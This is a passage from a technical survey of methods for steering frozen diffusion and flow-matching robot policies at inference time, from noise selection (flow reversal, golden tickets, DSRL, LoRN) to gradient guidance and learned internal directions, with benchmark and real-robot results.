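and performs only the remaining denoising steps. Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished chunk), as in flow-matching training. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this biased initialisation and tested it in a maze, with results that a later section gives. Yoneda and colleagues used the same idea in 2023 for shared autonomy, in which a person and a policy control a robot together. The system adds noise to the person's command, and the policy denoises it into a similar movement that is closer to the demonstrations.

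A larger t gives the user more control and the policy less. Near t = 1, the result stays close to the user's input, including its faults, so if the sketch passes through a wall, the result may too. Near t = 0, little of the input survives. Suppose the sketches for the left and right bowls differ by 2 units in some coordinate, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At t = 0.8, the gap between the sketches is 1.6 and the noise's standard deviation is 0.2, so they remain easy to tell apart. At t = 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the noise hides most of the difference in that coordinate.

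Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, found this method highly sensitive to the amount of noise and therefore hard to tune. They were comparing it with their own method, but the arithmetic above suggests why a setting that suits one task might not suit another.

### Running the sampler backwards

Flow reversal steering, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, converts the user's input into noise without adding any randomness. A deterministic sampler can run in reverse, starting from the user's chunk at t = 1 and subtracting the predicted velocity at each step:

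xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h · v(xₜ, t, o)

Here h is the step size, and v is the velocity that the policy's network predicts. The steps end at a noise vector at t = 0. The ordinary sampler then runs forwards from that vector, and the robot executes the resulting chunk.

If the steps were infinitely small, the forward run would return the user's chunk unchanged. With larger steps, the forward run doesn't retrace the backward one, because each forward step uses the velocity at a slightly different point from the matching backward step. Tang and colleagues use ten steps in each direction and find that the result resembles the user's chunk but looks more like the policy's own behaviour. For example, if the command is "move left", the arm moves left and also down towards an object on the table.

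The method therefore relies on a numerical error, and Tang and colleagues can only conjecture why the error helps. They tested the idea on a small model trained on four clusters of points, giving it 1,000 points from the empty space between the clusters. The round trip moved these points towards more probable regions, and moved them further with two steps than with ten. The number of steps therefore plays a similar role to t in biased initialisation, with fewer steps favouring the policy over the user's input.

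Because the input can be crude, Tang and colleagues let a person or a vision-language model choose only a direction for the gripper. A program turns that direction into a straight movement and uses it as the chunk to reverse. The person or model can also leave the policy unsteered, for instance during a delicate grasp. In LIBERO, a set of simulated household manipulation tasks, the base policy succeeded at most once in 50 attempts on each of 42 tasks. Flow reversal with a vision-language model raised the success rate by at least 10 percentage points on 11 of these tasks, while biased initialisation did so on four and ranking several samples did so on three. Directly executing the straight movements helped on some tasks but lowered performance overall.

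Flow reversal helped less in a later test. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu et al., 2026) reimplemented it as a baseline for a competing method and supplied it with target positions from the simulator. On 62 difficult LIBERO tasks, it raised the success rate of the VLA π0.5 from 5.3% to 7.2%. On a real arm, the score rose from 32% to 45%, with about 40 trials per method and partial successes counted as half. An author who knew which method was running judged the real-arm trials.

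### One noise vector for every situation

Both methods above need a new input from the user for every chunk. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, instead look for a single noise vector that the policy can use for every chunk in every episode of a task. They call such a vector a golden ticket if it performs better than ordinary sampling. The simplest search has five steps:

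1. Draw N noise vectors from the usual Gaussian distribution.
2. For each vector, run the robot from M starting situations, using that vector for every chunk.
3. Average the total reward over the M runs.
4. Keep the vector with the highest average.
5. Compare it with ordinary sampling in new starting situations.

The last step guards against luck. If every vector had a true success rate of 50%, about three out of 100 would still succeed in all five of their runs. For a fixed amount of robot time, testing more vectors means fewer runs for each and a greater risk of picking a lucky one.

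A more efficient version, the cross-entropy method, searches in rounds. After each round it takes the best-scoring vectors, moves the mean and spread of the Gaussian towards theirs, and draws the next batch from the new distribution. It can also drop poor vectors after a few runs to save time for the promising ones. Neither version needs a gradient or access to the policy's internals.

Golden tickets outperformed ordinary sampling on 46 of 51 tasks, most of them simulated, and at least matched it on 49. That count includes improvements of any size, and some searches were very large, with up to 5,000 vectors and 100 starting situations for each. On simulated tasks where a robot puts an eggplant in a sink, for example, a large search raised the success rate from 21% to 100%, while searches averaging fewer than 100 vectors reached 69%. The four real-robot tasks needed less than an hour of robot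 time each:

| Task | Episodes used in the search | Success before | Success after | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 150 | 80% | 98% | 50 |
| Assemble a piston | 61 | 60% | 88% | 25 |
| Pick up a banana | 50 | 50% | 68% | 50 |
| Push a cup | 50 | 40% | 100% | 10 |

The search for the block task compared only six vectors. One succeeded in 98% of the test episodes and another in 4% (2 of 50). Patil, Biza and colleagues have no theory that explains why a constant vector works so well. It may push every chunk slightly in the same direction, so that the effects add up over an episode, whereas the effects of fresh noise largely cancel out.

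A user can reuse the runs from one random search for several objectives by scoring them again for each one. Patil, Biza and colleagues tested 400 noise vectors on a simulated picking task. Across vectors, success rates ranged from about 5% to nearly 100%, and the average length of a successful episode ranged from 180 to 220 steps. A user could keep one vector for speed and another for reliability, and switch between them with no further robot time. The methods in the previous section usually require retraining when the user's preference changes.

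The number of vectors a random search needs to try depends on how common good vectors are, and surprisingly little on how many numbers each vector contains. In one simulated task with 28-number noise vectors, only 2.5% of 200 sampled vectors did better than ordinary sampling. At that rate, a search of 100 vectors has a 92% chance of including at least one that does better. With the VLA π0, whose noise vectors have 1,600 numbers, more than half of the sampled vectors did better on one LIBERO task. But a single vector can't change with what the robot sees, so if different situations call for different vectors, the search can only find a compromise.

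### A small policy that picks the noise

Diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), the method of Wagenmaker and colleagues, removes that restriction. It trains a small network to look at the observation and choose a suitable noise vector for each chunk. The large policy stays frozen, and the small network treats it as part of the robot's surroundings. From the small network's point of view, choosing z is the action, and the rest follows from it:

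reward: r̃(o, z) = r(o, F(o, z))

next observation: P̃(o′ | o, z) = P(o′ | o, F(o, z))

Here r is the ordinary reward for a chunk, and P is the probability of seeing o′ after the robot executes that chunk. These definitions give a complete decision problem in which the actions are noise vectors instead of robot movements, so almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. Training never sends a gradient through the denoising steps, which avoids the instability described in the previous section.

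Learning the value of each noise vector separately would waste experience, because many vectors lead to nearly the same movement. Wagenmaker and colleagues call this overlap noise aliasing and exploit it with two critics:

1. An action critic learns from the robot's experience how good each executed chunk was. It can also learn from old recordings, which contain movements but no noise vectors.
2. A noise critic draws random noise vectors and runs the frozen policy on them without moving the robot. It learns to give each vector the value that the action critic gives the resulting chunk.
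3. The small network learns to choose the vectors that the noise critic values most.

If a grasp fails once, the noise critic can lower its rating for every vector that leads to that grasp, including vectors the robot has never tried. In one simulated task, this halved the practice needed.

The real-robot experiments used a simpler version without noise aliasing. A policy trained on ten demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and after about 40 episodes of DSRL it succeeded in 9 of 10. With π0, success at switching on a toaster rose from 5 to 18 out of 20 after 80 episodes. The reward in these experiments depended only on whether the attempt succeeded. Ten or 20 test attempts give only a rough success rate, but these gains are too large to be luck. In simulation, DPPO and the other competing methods needed at least five to ten times as much practice as DSRL.

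A reward can also express how the user wants the robot to do its job. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) applied DSRL to a simulated robot that moves among pedestrians. They penalised the robot whenever it passed people on the wrong side, and it learned to keep left or right as required. Their base policy imitated three separately trained policies, which gave it more than one way of passing people.

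This study also measured success rates during training, when an exploring robot might hit someone. DPPO and a method that learns corrections to the robot's actions both lost a substantial part of the base policy's success rate, at least temporarily. DSRL lost almost nothing in two of the four scenarios and slightly more in the others, probably because even a poorly chosen noise vector usually leads to a movement that the frozen policy has learned. Nagahisa and colleagues also kept every number in the vector between −3 and 3, a range that covers nearly all the values used to train the policy.

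DSRL struggles if the robot never succeeds at first, because it has no reward to learn from. Flow reversal can provide a first success. Tang and colleagues chose ten tasks that their base policy almost never completed and gave DSRL a single successful run that a vision-language model had steered. Ordinary DSRL ended at a success rate of about 30%, while the version given the successful run learned faster and ended considerably higher.

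With enough successful runs, reinforcement learning becomes unnecessary. Tang and colleagues had a person steer the robot through ten successful runs of each of six real tasks, recovered the noise vectors by flow reversal, and trained a small network to imitate them. Training took less than a minute and raised the average success rate by 60 percentage points. A network of similar size that imitated the movements directly failed completely. In an unfamiliar situation, that network may produce a meaningless movement, whereas the frozen policy usually turns even an unsuitable noise vector into a sensible movement.

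### Low-rank steering for very large models

The noise vector can be too large for a small network to control number by number. World-action models have this problem because they predict future video together with the robot's actions, so they start from video noise as well as action noise. In Cosmos3-Edge, one of three such models studied in *LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026), the video noise has 506,880 numbers.

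Large noise vectors also create a problem of scale. A Gaussian noise vector with D numbers has a length close to √D, and the relative variation around that length shrinks as D grows, from about 13% for 28 numbers to 0.1% for 506,880. Vectors that large therefore almost never have any other length during training. When Liu and colleagues scaled the noise for Cosmos3-Edge up or down by more than 5%, the model failed. Another model they tested tolerated lengths from 0.1 to 1.2 times the usual. DSRL applied directly to Cosmos3-Edge's video noise produced vectors 0.003 times the usual length and never succeeded.

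Their method, low-rank noise steering (LoRN), lets a small network choose just 32 numbers, u. A fixed random matrix B, whose columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other, converts them into a direction d = Bu / ‖u‖ in the full noise space. LoRN then mixes this direction with a fresh Gaussian vector g:

z = √(1 − s²) · g + s · √D · d

The strength s lies between 0 and 1. On average, the first term contributes (1 − s²) · D to the squared length of z and the second contributes s² · D, so the total is D for every s. The network can therefore steer strongly without making the noise longer or shorter than the noise the model was trained on.

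With only 32 random directions out of half a million, LoRN can probably still reach a useful noise vector if such vectors are not too rare. At full strength, the vectors it can reach include at least 32 independent random draws. If a fraction q of all noise vectors would improve the outcome in some situation, the chance that LoRN can reach none of them is at most (1 − q)³². For q = 20%, that is less than 0.1%, however large D is. This bound covers only whether a good vector is within reach, and the network still has to learn to find it.

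Liu and colleagues measured average success rates over ten combinations of model and task of 43.0% without steering, 50.1% with DSRL on the action noise and 69.2% with LoRN on the video noise. Much of the difference comes from which noise is steered, since LoRN gained less when it steered the action noise. Redrawing the video noise changed the robot's actions 3.3 to 6.1 times as much as redrawing the action noise, and a developer can measure this ratio before any training. On π0 and a smaller diffusion policy, which have only action noise, the success rates of LoRN and DSRL were within three percentage points of each other on every task.

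On a real two-armed robot, a base policy failed all ten attempts at each of two tasks. Networks trained only in simulation improved its results. With LoRN, the policy put a cube in a bowl in 6 of 10 attempts and a marker in a cup in 4 of 10. With DSRL, it succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts at each task, so these trials don't clearly show which method is better.

### When the noise barely changes the action

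The overlap that speeds up DSRL also limits every method in this section. If nearly all noise vectors lead to the same movement, there is little to choose between them. Gökmen and colleagues measured how strongly π0.5 responds to its noise. For a small change δ in the noise, the change in the finished chunk is approximately

Δx ≈ Ψ · δ, where Ψ = ∂F/∂z

The sampler compresses a broad cloud of noise vectors into a narrow cloud of chunks, and the ratio of their probability densities measures the total compression. In their LIBERO tests, both noise and chunks had 320 dimensions. The typical log-density was about −454 for the noise and 1,715 for the chunks, so the average compression per dimension was

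exp( (−454 − 1,715) / 320 ) ≈ 0.001

A one-unit change in the noise therefore moves the action by about 0.001 in the policy's own units. At that rate, moving the action by 0.1 would require a noise change of nearly 100, while the entire noise vector normally has a length of about 18. The 0.001 figure is a geometric mean over 320 directions, and some directions have a much stronger effect. These directions vary with the observation and the noise itself, so Gökmen and colleagues could not identify a fixed set to use every time.

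In a toy test, Gökmen and colleagues trained a small flow-matching policy to move to one of two objects on a plane. The instruction named an object, but every demonstration went to the nearer one, so the policy learned to ignore the instruction. In 300 test cases, the instruction named the farther object, and each method had to end the movement within 2 centimetres of a target in that object's direction. The noise search in the table uses gradients through the frozen sampler to reduce the distance to the target. The last row shows their own method, which adds learned pushes during denoising; the next section explains it.

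| Method | Cases that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.3% |
| Best of 1,024 random noise vectors | 3.0% |
| Flow reversal | 1.0% |
| Noise search, 100 steps | 25.0% |
| Noise search, 1,000 steps | 89.7% |
| Noise search restricted to plausible lengths, 300 steps | 7.0% |
| Pushes at every denoising step, 2 optimisation steps | 88.0% |

Suitable noise vectors existed, but far outside the usual range. Successful searches typically ended at a vector of length 11.6, and a random two-dimensional Gaussian vector is at least that long about 6 times in 10³⁰. Excluding such vectors removed most of the benefit, although the restricted search also had fewer steps than the longest search.

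The same pattern appeared with π0.5 on the 62 difficult LIBERO tasks. Gökmen and colleagues took 205 moments when the policy was failing and estimated how often random noise would bring the gripper within 2 centimetres of a nearby target. The median estimate was about 1 in 10²². When q is that small, (1 − q)³² is practically one, so LoRN's guarantee is useless for such a target and sampling more candidates wouldn't help.

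A gradient search over the noise, with 100 steps per chunk, raised the success rate from 4.6% to 15.6% but took 9.8 seconds for each call to the policy. Pushes during denoising reached 19.9% and took 0.5 seconds. The system has to repeat the noise search for every chunk, because a change to the noise that works in one scene often has a different effect in another. When Gökmen and colleagues transferred these changes between tasks, only 35.5% of them moved the gripper to within 2 centimetres of where they had moved it originally. Optimising a score this hard can also exploit faults in the score, which a later section covers.

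These results are compatible with the large gains from golden tickets and DSRL. Gökmen and colleagues searched for one particular movement that the policy almost never made, whereas most of the successful experiments started from tasks the policy already completed some of the time. The policies also differed in how much their movements varied. When Gökmen and colleagues trained their toy policy on less precise demonstrations, its movements spread over about 2 centimetres instead of 0.09, and the noise search reached the target in every case.

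Wagenmaker and colleagues say they have no clear way to predict how much a given policy can improve through the choice of noise. Sampling repeatedly from one observation gives at least a rough indication. Gökmen and colleagues tried 32 noise vectors in a LIBERO scene where π0.5 was told to pick up the butter at the front, and it picked up something else every time. With flow reversal, it still picked up the wrong object with 30 of the 32.

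## Guidance: pushing the sample at every denoising step

Choosing the initial noise has little effect on a policy such as π0.5, because the denoising steps turn most noise vectors into similar movements. Guidance instead adds a small push to the partly denoised action chunk at each step, in a direction that raises the score, and the frozen policy continues from the altered chunk.

Gökmen and colleagues explain the advantage with the same kind of sensitivity that they measured for the noise. Let Ψₜ be the change in the finished chunk per unit change in the sample at time t, which again runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1. Small extra velocities Δvₜ then move the finished chunk by approximately

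Δx ≈ ∫₀¹ Ψₜ · Δvₜ dt

A change to the initial noise is multiplied by Ψ₀, which is very small in π0.5. Near the end of denoising, Ψₜ is close to the identity, so a push carries over to the finished chunk almost in full.

### One guided step

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced this kind of steering for image models in 2021 under the name classifier guidance. Unlike classifier-free guidance, it needs no labels in the policy's training, because the push comes from a separate score. Ye, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Diff*, write out the calculation for a robot's diffusion policy. It starts from the fact that a partly denoised chunk is a mixture of a finished chunk and noise:

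xₖ = √āₖ · x₀ + √(1 − āₖ) · noise

The number āₖ follows a fixed schedule, from nearly 0 at the start of denoising to nearly 1 at the end. A guided step then goes as follows:

1. The policy's network predicts the noise in the current sample, ε̂ = ε(o, xₖ, k).
2. Removing all of the predicted noise at once gives an estimate of the finished chunk. This is Tweedie's formula: x̂₀ = (xₖ − √(1 − āₖ) · ε̂) / √āₖ.
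3. The score function rates the estimate, r(x̂₀).
4. Differentiating the score gives the gradient g = ∇r(x̂₀), the direction in which small changes to the chunk raise the score fastest.
5. The gradient, multiplied by a strength β, corrects the noise prediction: ε̃ = ε̂ − β · (√āₖ / √(1 − āₖ)) · g.
6. The sampler takes its usual denoising step with ε̃ in place of ε̂, and the cycle repeats from the new sample.

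The factor in front of g makes β easy to interpret. Putting ε̃ back into Tweedie's formula gives x̂₀ + β · g, so each correction shifts the estimated chunk by β times the gradient.

Suppose a single number describes where the gripper ends up, with the left bowl at −1 and the right bowl at +1. The user wants the right bowl, so the score is r(x) = −(x − 1)². At a step where √āₖ = 0.6 and √(1 − āₖ) = 0.8, the sample is at 0.2 and the network predicts noise of 1.0. Tweedie's formula estimates the final position as (0.2 − 0.8) / 0.6 = −1, so the policy is heading for the left bowl. The gradient of the score at −1 is 4. With β = 0.1, the corrected noise prediction is 1.0 − 0.1 · 0.75 · 4 = 0.7, which moves the estimate from −1 to −0.6. The sampler removes only part of the noise in this step, and the network predicts the noise again in the next.

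Guidance works the same way in flow matching, but it acts on the velocity. Following the predicted velocity for the remaining time gives the estimate x̂ = xₜ + (1 − t) · v(xₜ, t, o). The push then changes the velocity to v + β · g.

### Why the score needs a clean estimate

In the example, the noisy sample at 0.2 is closer to the right bowl than to the left one. Scoring it directly would make the arm appear more than halfway to the right bowl, although the policy was about to go left. The problem is worse with a full action chunk, because a noisy chunk is a jagged path that no robot would follow. Distances measured along it mean little, and the training data for a learned score usually contains no such paths.

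*QPILOTS* (2026) describes a method that follows the gradient of a learned critic, computed on the clean estimate. On OGBench, a set of 50 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the method reached an average success rate of 89% after practice. The best of three versions of classifier guidance that use noisy actions reached 67%. The classifier guidance results came from an earlier study, and the methods also scale the push differently, so the clean estimate may not account for the whole gap.

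When the score comes from a trained model rather than a hand-written distance, the developer can instead train that model on noisy inputs. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) adds noise to the actions in its training data, using the same schedule as the policy, so its model can rate a partly denoised chunk directly.

The clean estimate is less reliable early in denoising, when Tweedie's formula averages over all the outputs still possible. If both bowls are equally likely, the estimate lies between them, where the arm would never go, and its gradient can mislead. The next section discusses the effect on the final distribution. The simpler version of *QPILOTS* uses the estimate despite this error and leaves only the first step unguided, because pure noise contains no information about the action to come.

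A more elaborate version trains a second network to draw several possible finished actions from each partly denoised one. On OGBench it averaged 48% before practice, against 44% for the simple version, and 90% against 89% afterwards. With a frozen π0.5, it was no better overall, perhaps because the second network had learned from public demonstrations that cover only a small part of π0.5's training data.

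### How hard to push

The strength β takes the place of λ, the weight in the tilted distribution, but developers usually set it by trial and error. If β is too small, the policy's own updates undo each push and the sample ends in its usual mode. In the example above, β = 0.5 would move the estimate to the right-hand bowl in one step, and β = 1 would overshoot to +3, where no demonstration went.

Du and Song explain that overshooting does lasting damage because a strong push moves the sample away from the noisy chunks on which the network trained, making its next noise prediction wrong. Later steps build on that error, and the resulting movement can be jerky or incoherent. In *PPGuide*, Wang, Jha and colleagues (2026) varied the guidance strength on a precise insertion task. Success rose above the unguided level over a range of strengths, then fell as the push became stronger.

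The best guidance strength also changes during denoising. Ye, Ha and colleagues found that explicit penalties worked best in late steps, when the path had taken shape and violations were well defined. Pushing the policy towards a remembered example worked best early, probably because the sample had not yet settled into a mode. An early push can change which object the policy reaches for without having to move an almost finished chunk, as a late push would.

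Several methods adjust the guidance strength automatically. *QPILOTS* rescales the gradient to the length of the policy's velocity, then multiplies it by a coefficient. It tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with π0.5, so the push was at most 30% as large as the policy's velocity. The coefficient still needs tuning for each task.

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VLS*, adjust the strength from one action chunk to the next:

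β = β_max · sigmoid(1 − R / R₁)

R is the latest chunk's score, R₁ is the score of the first chunk in the same stage of the task, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The first chunk gets half the maximum strength. If the score then triples, the strength falls to 12% of the maximum, so the policy mostly controls the final, delicate movements. This works only for positive scores. With a negative score, such as minus a distance, R / R₁ would shrink as the robot got closer and the push would become stronger.

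*VG-Steer* searches for a suitable guidance strength at every denoising step. It scales the gradient to length one, tries different distances along it and keeps the one with the best score. If no distance improves the score, the step stays unguided. The paper tests the method with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the LIBERO tasks, for example by moving the objects or changing the goal. On these two kinds of change, the unguided policy succeeded in 26.3% of trials. Guidance with a fixed step size lowered that to 23.8%, searching for the distance raised it to 35.0%, and also normalising the gradient brought it to 37.5%. The 23.8% and 35.0% figures come from fewer trials, but the search clearly made guidance helpful rather than harmful.

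### Where the push comes from

The guided step is similar in all these methods. They differ mainly in the score, which determines what the user can ask for and what someone has to prepare beforehand.

| Source of the push | What the score measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Click or sketch | Distance from the user's point or path | A calibrated camera and a person |
| Written limit | Excess force, or entry into a forbidden area | A force predictor or a map of the area |
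| Dynamics model | Likeness of the predicted outcome to example images | Robot recordings and images of outcomes |
| Vision-language model | Whatever its generated code specifies | A depth camera and a model that writes code |
| Value function | Expected future reward | Robot practice with a reward |
| Success predictor | Signs that a chunk leads to success or failure | Past attempts marked as successes or failures |
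| Retrieved demonstration | Deviation from distances in an earlier run | At least one successful run and object detection |

### Clicks and written limits

The gradient of the distance defined earlier for a clicked point pulls each of the trajectory's T positions towards the point with a strength of 1/T at any distance. The pull doesn't weaken as the gripper approaches the object, so it can disturb the grasp. Ye, Ha and colleagues use the squared distance for goal positions, which makes the pull proportional to the distance. This pull weakens near the target but can be too strong far from it.

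The same study uses other scores for robots that care for people. To keep the contact force below a person's limit F, the score is

r(x) = − Σ [ max(0, f̂ₜ − F) ]²

where f̂ₜ is the force that a small network predicts at each position. As long as the predicted force stays below F, the score and its gradient are zero, and the policy acts as if unguided. A similar formula keeps the robot away from sore skin.

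In simulation, Ye, Ha and colleagues compared these formulas with guidance from a trained classifier. The classifier reduced violations but lowered success on three of five tasks, for example from 62% to 54% when washing a person in bed. The written formulas cut violations on that task by about half and did not lower success on any of the five. Adding remembered examples of suitable behaviour raised success at washing to 74%. All these penalties are soft, so a chunk can still exceed the limit. The researchers therefore recommend separate hard safeguards for real use.

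### Predicting the outcome

A distance describes where the gripper goes but says nothing about whether a drawer ends up open. Du and Song let the user specify the outcome with images. Their dynamics model takes the current camera image and a candidate chunk, and predicts features of the scene at the end of the episode. If ẑ is that prediction, z⁺ᵢ are the features of images showing wanted outcomes and z⁻ⱼ those of unwanted ones, the score is

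r = log Σᵢ exp( −‖z⁺ᵢ − ẑ‖² / σ ) − log Σⱼ exp( −‖z⁻ⱼ − ẑ‖² / σ )

The constant σ sets how quickly an image's influence falls with distance. The closest images contribute most to each sum, so a user can supply several acceptable outcomes without pushing the robot towards their average.

Du and Song tested the method in CALVIN, a simulated desk with a drawer, a door, a switch, a button and loose cubes. On the fixed parts, the robot performed the requested behaviour in 70% of trials on average, 8.7 times as often as without guidance. A policy trained to accept a goal image did better on these tasks. But when the images showed the right drawer position but everything else arranged at random, that policy succeeded in fewer than 10% of trials, and guidance succeeded 5.4 times as often. Guidance can average over several imperfect images, whereas the trained policy had to act on a single image unlike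 those in its training.

Even when only 1% of the original demonstrations of turning on a switch remained in the policy's training data, guidance still produced that behaviour in 40% of trials. With guidance, a real robot running a publicly available policy for placing cups on saucers selected the requested cup colour in 72.5% of trials. This policy had no training data on computer mice, although the dynamics model did. Guiding the policy to touch a mouse doubled the number of contacts, but the robot still favoured the cup.

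### Rewards written as code

Liu, Singh and colleagues have a vision-language model write the reward function. Other vision models first locate the relevant objects and represent them as a few 3D points. The vision-language model then divides the task into stages and writes a short program for each, which calculates a reward from the planned movement and these points. The programs use only differentiable operations, so the system can calculate the reward's gradient without involving the vision-language model. As the robot works, the system monitors the reward and uses the vision-language model to decide when to move to the next stage or retry.

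The method pushes a batch of candidates together. In early steps, a repelling force keeps them apart. At every step, the system also copies high-scoring candidates and drops low-scoring ones, as the next section explains. In CALVIN, the method reached 87% on the fixed parts and 94% on the cubes, ahead of Du and Song's method on both. On the two LIBERO-PRO changes, it raised the success rate of a version of π0.5 from 23.7% to 36.8%. In one test, a real robot had to put a mug on a plate, though the policy had not been trained to handle the mug. The unguided policy failed completely, and the guided one scored 40% over 20 trials.

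It is unclear how much of this comes from the gradient. When Liu, Singh and colleagues removed the gradient in CALVIN, success collapsed, whereas removing the copying and dropping had a smaller effect. *VG-Steer* reproduced their method with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO and found that the gradient without the copying and dropping lowered success from 26.3% to 19.4%, while the complete method raised it to 29.8%. The base policies and tasks differ, so both findings can hold. When the gradient is badly scaled, copying and dropping candidates may prevent it from lowering success.

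### Value functions and success predictors

Because a value function estimates future reward, its gradient can push the sample toward a movement that is rewarded only later. *Steering Diffusion Policies with Value-Guided Denoising* (Hanming Ye, 2025) trains a value function through reinforcement learning while keeping the policy frozen. It reports substantially higher success on simulated manipulation tasks than earlier methods that combine reinforcement learning with diffusion.

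*QPILOTS* uses several critics and subtracts a penalty where they disagree, which discourages pushes towards actions that only one critic rates highly. It averages 90% on OGBench, against 85% for the best method that trains the policy on the critic and 60% for DSRL, which learns to choose the initial noise. Before any practice, it was only slightly ahead of the best method that trains the policy, at 48% against 46%. The policy also kept learning from new data during these tests, so the results do not isolate the effect of guidance.

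The results are clearer on six LIBERO tasks with a frozen π0.5. The policy initially succeeded in 5% to 50% of attempts, and a new critic learned each task over 500,000 simulated steps. The simple version of the method improved on the unguided policy in all six tasks and did best in five. Its lead over DSRL ranged from 4%, which is within the margin of error, to 55%. Guidance from a critic can improve a large frozen policy considerably, but training the critic requires a reward and many steps of practice.

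Wang, Jha and colleagues need only past attempts marked as successes or failures. The difficulty is that a failed attempt contains many harmless movements, so labelling all of its chunks as bad would mislead the predictor. They solve this in four steps:

1. They collect attempts from versions of the policy saved at different points in its training.
2. A network learns to predict whether a whole attempt succeeded, and assigns each chunk a weight for its influence on the prediction.
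3. Chunks with high weights become examples of success or failure, depending on how the attempt ended. The rest, more than ten times as many, count as irrelevant.
4. A small classifier learns to recognise the three kinds, and its gradient guides the policy.

The push away from failure has to be much stronger than the push towards success. A movement that matters for success, such as closing the gripper, is right only at one moment, so a constant push towards it disrupts the rest of the task.

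On eight simulated tasks, each tested with two versions of the base policy, success rates changed by −2 to +12 percentage points, with an average gain of about 5. Wang, Jha and colleagues report the best results from a limited search over settings, so the average gain with settings fixed in advance is probably smaller. The method also needs a policy that already succeeds sometimes, because otherwise it has no examples of success.

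### Following an earlier run

*VG-Steer* derives its score from a successful run in a similar scene. A vision-language model chooses which distances matter in each phase, such as the height of the gripper above a cable, and the system records how they changed during the run. In the new scene, it finds the corresponding objects and penalises differences from the recorded values:

r(x) = −½ · Σₙ Σₜ wₙ · ( dₙ,ₜ(x) − d*ₙ,ₜ )²

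Here dₙ,ₜ(x) is the nth distance that chunk x would produce at step t, d*ₙ,ₜ is its value in the earlier run, and wₙ is its importance. The score can also include the gripper's orientation and opening, so it describes how to approach an object as well as where the object is.

The real-robot tests used a π0.5 policy fine-tuned on 28 demonstrations of putting cables in a bag, and one successful run of that policy as the reference. The cable's starting position varied in distance from the training positions, measured in standard deviations:

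| Cable position | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 standard deviations | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 2 to 4.5 | 8 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| Beyond 4.5 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Guidance extended the area where the policy worked, but only by a limited distance. In a second test, a cable, a banana and a spoon lay on the table together. The robot reached for the named object in 54% of 24 trials without guidance and 96% with it. It bagged the object less often, in 33% of trials without guidance and 63% with it, because the policy had never learned to grasp a banana or a spoon.

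These tests used real cameras and object detection. The LIBERO-PRO results above used exact object labels from the simulator, and performance on LIBERO-PRO fell substantially when the system had to detect the objects itself.

### Learned directions inside the network

The methods so far push the action chunk directly. Gökmen and colleagues instead add offsets to the network's internal representation of the chunk, a method they call contrastive direction steering. At each denoising step, the network holds a list of numbers hᵢ for each action i in the chunk, and the method changes it to

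hᵢ + α₁ · b₁,ᵢ + … + α₆₄ · b₆₄,ᵢ

The 64 offsets b, or directions, are fixed after training, and the strengths α stay the same for all denoising steps of a chunk. The policy's weights do not change.

The directions come from existing demonstrations, without labels or rewards. Training mixes a recorded chunk with noise and runs the network twice, with and without a direction, to find how the direction changes the predicted velocity. A contrastive objective adjusts the directions so that each has a similar effect in every scene but a different effect from the others. A penalty discourages changes unlike any demonstrated movement. Training does not specify what each direction should do, so Gökmen and colleagues measure afterward how far each one moves the gripper on average.

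At run time, a person or a vision-language model supplies a target position, and the system chooses the strengths in one of two ways. The faster way, lookup, uses the single direction whose measured effect best matches the required correction. If the gripper needs to end 6 centimetres further right and a direction moves it 2 centimetres right per unit of strength, the strength α is 3. The more accurate way starts from a guess and takes two gradient steps on all 64 strengths to reduce the distance between the gripper's predicted end position and the target. It runs the sampler to the end at each step, so it scores a finished chunk and doesn't need Tweedie's formula.

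On the same 62 hard LIBERO tasks as in the noise experiments, the gradient version raised π0.5's success rate from 5.3% to 20.6%, and the lookup version raised it to 17.4%. With random directions in place of the learned ones, the success rate was 4.9%, so the gain depends on the contrastive training.

The base policy had no access to the target position, so some of the gain comes from the extra information. Gökmen and colleagues measured this with a simple controller that moves the gripper straight towards the target and hands over to the policy 8 centimetres away. It reached 16.7% success on the hard tasks, not far below the full method. But on LIBERO-PRO, the same controller reduced average success from 58.9% to 36.6%, while contrastive direction steering raised it to 63.8%. Steering inside the policy lets the robot keep using what it has learned about approaching objects and avoiding obstacles.

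These targets came from the simulator. When a vision-language model pointed to the objects instead, success on the hard tasks was 17.1%, compared with 20.3% for simulator targets in the same test. Most of the gain therefore remains when the targets contain realistic errors.

In the real-arm trials where flow reversal scored 45%, contrastive direction steering raised the average score from 32% to 79%. The rate of full success rose from 28% to 67%. The largest gain was on putting corn on a blue plate, from 0% to 90%. The score fell to 75% on putting a fork and spoon on the plate, which the unguided policy did every time. Each of these task scores comes from only three to five trials.

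Gökmen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of steering cannot produce a chunk that the base policy gives zero probability. This limit is weak in practice. In their test on π0.5, the steered and unsteered probability densities of a chunk typically differed by a factor of about e¹⁶⁷⁵, so guidance produces movements that ordinary sampling would never reach. The practical limit is the policy's skill, because the method steers only the gripper's position and leaves grasping and releasing to the policy.

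### Harm where the policy was already right

LIBERO-PRO also includes changes that don't affect the correct movement, such as a different-looking object or a reworded instruction. Unguided policies do well on these tasks, but guidance made them worse. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of two VLAs and two world-action models before and after contrastive direction steering.

| Tasks | π0.5 | π0 | FastWAM | Cosmos Policy |
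|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard LIBERO tasks | 5.3 → 20.6 | 2.2 → 8.2 | 1.3 → 10.1 | 2.7 → 10.3 |
| Objects moved | 26.6 → 45.6 | 5.0 → 20.5 | 0.6 → 20.9 | 3.2 → 24.2 |
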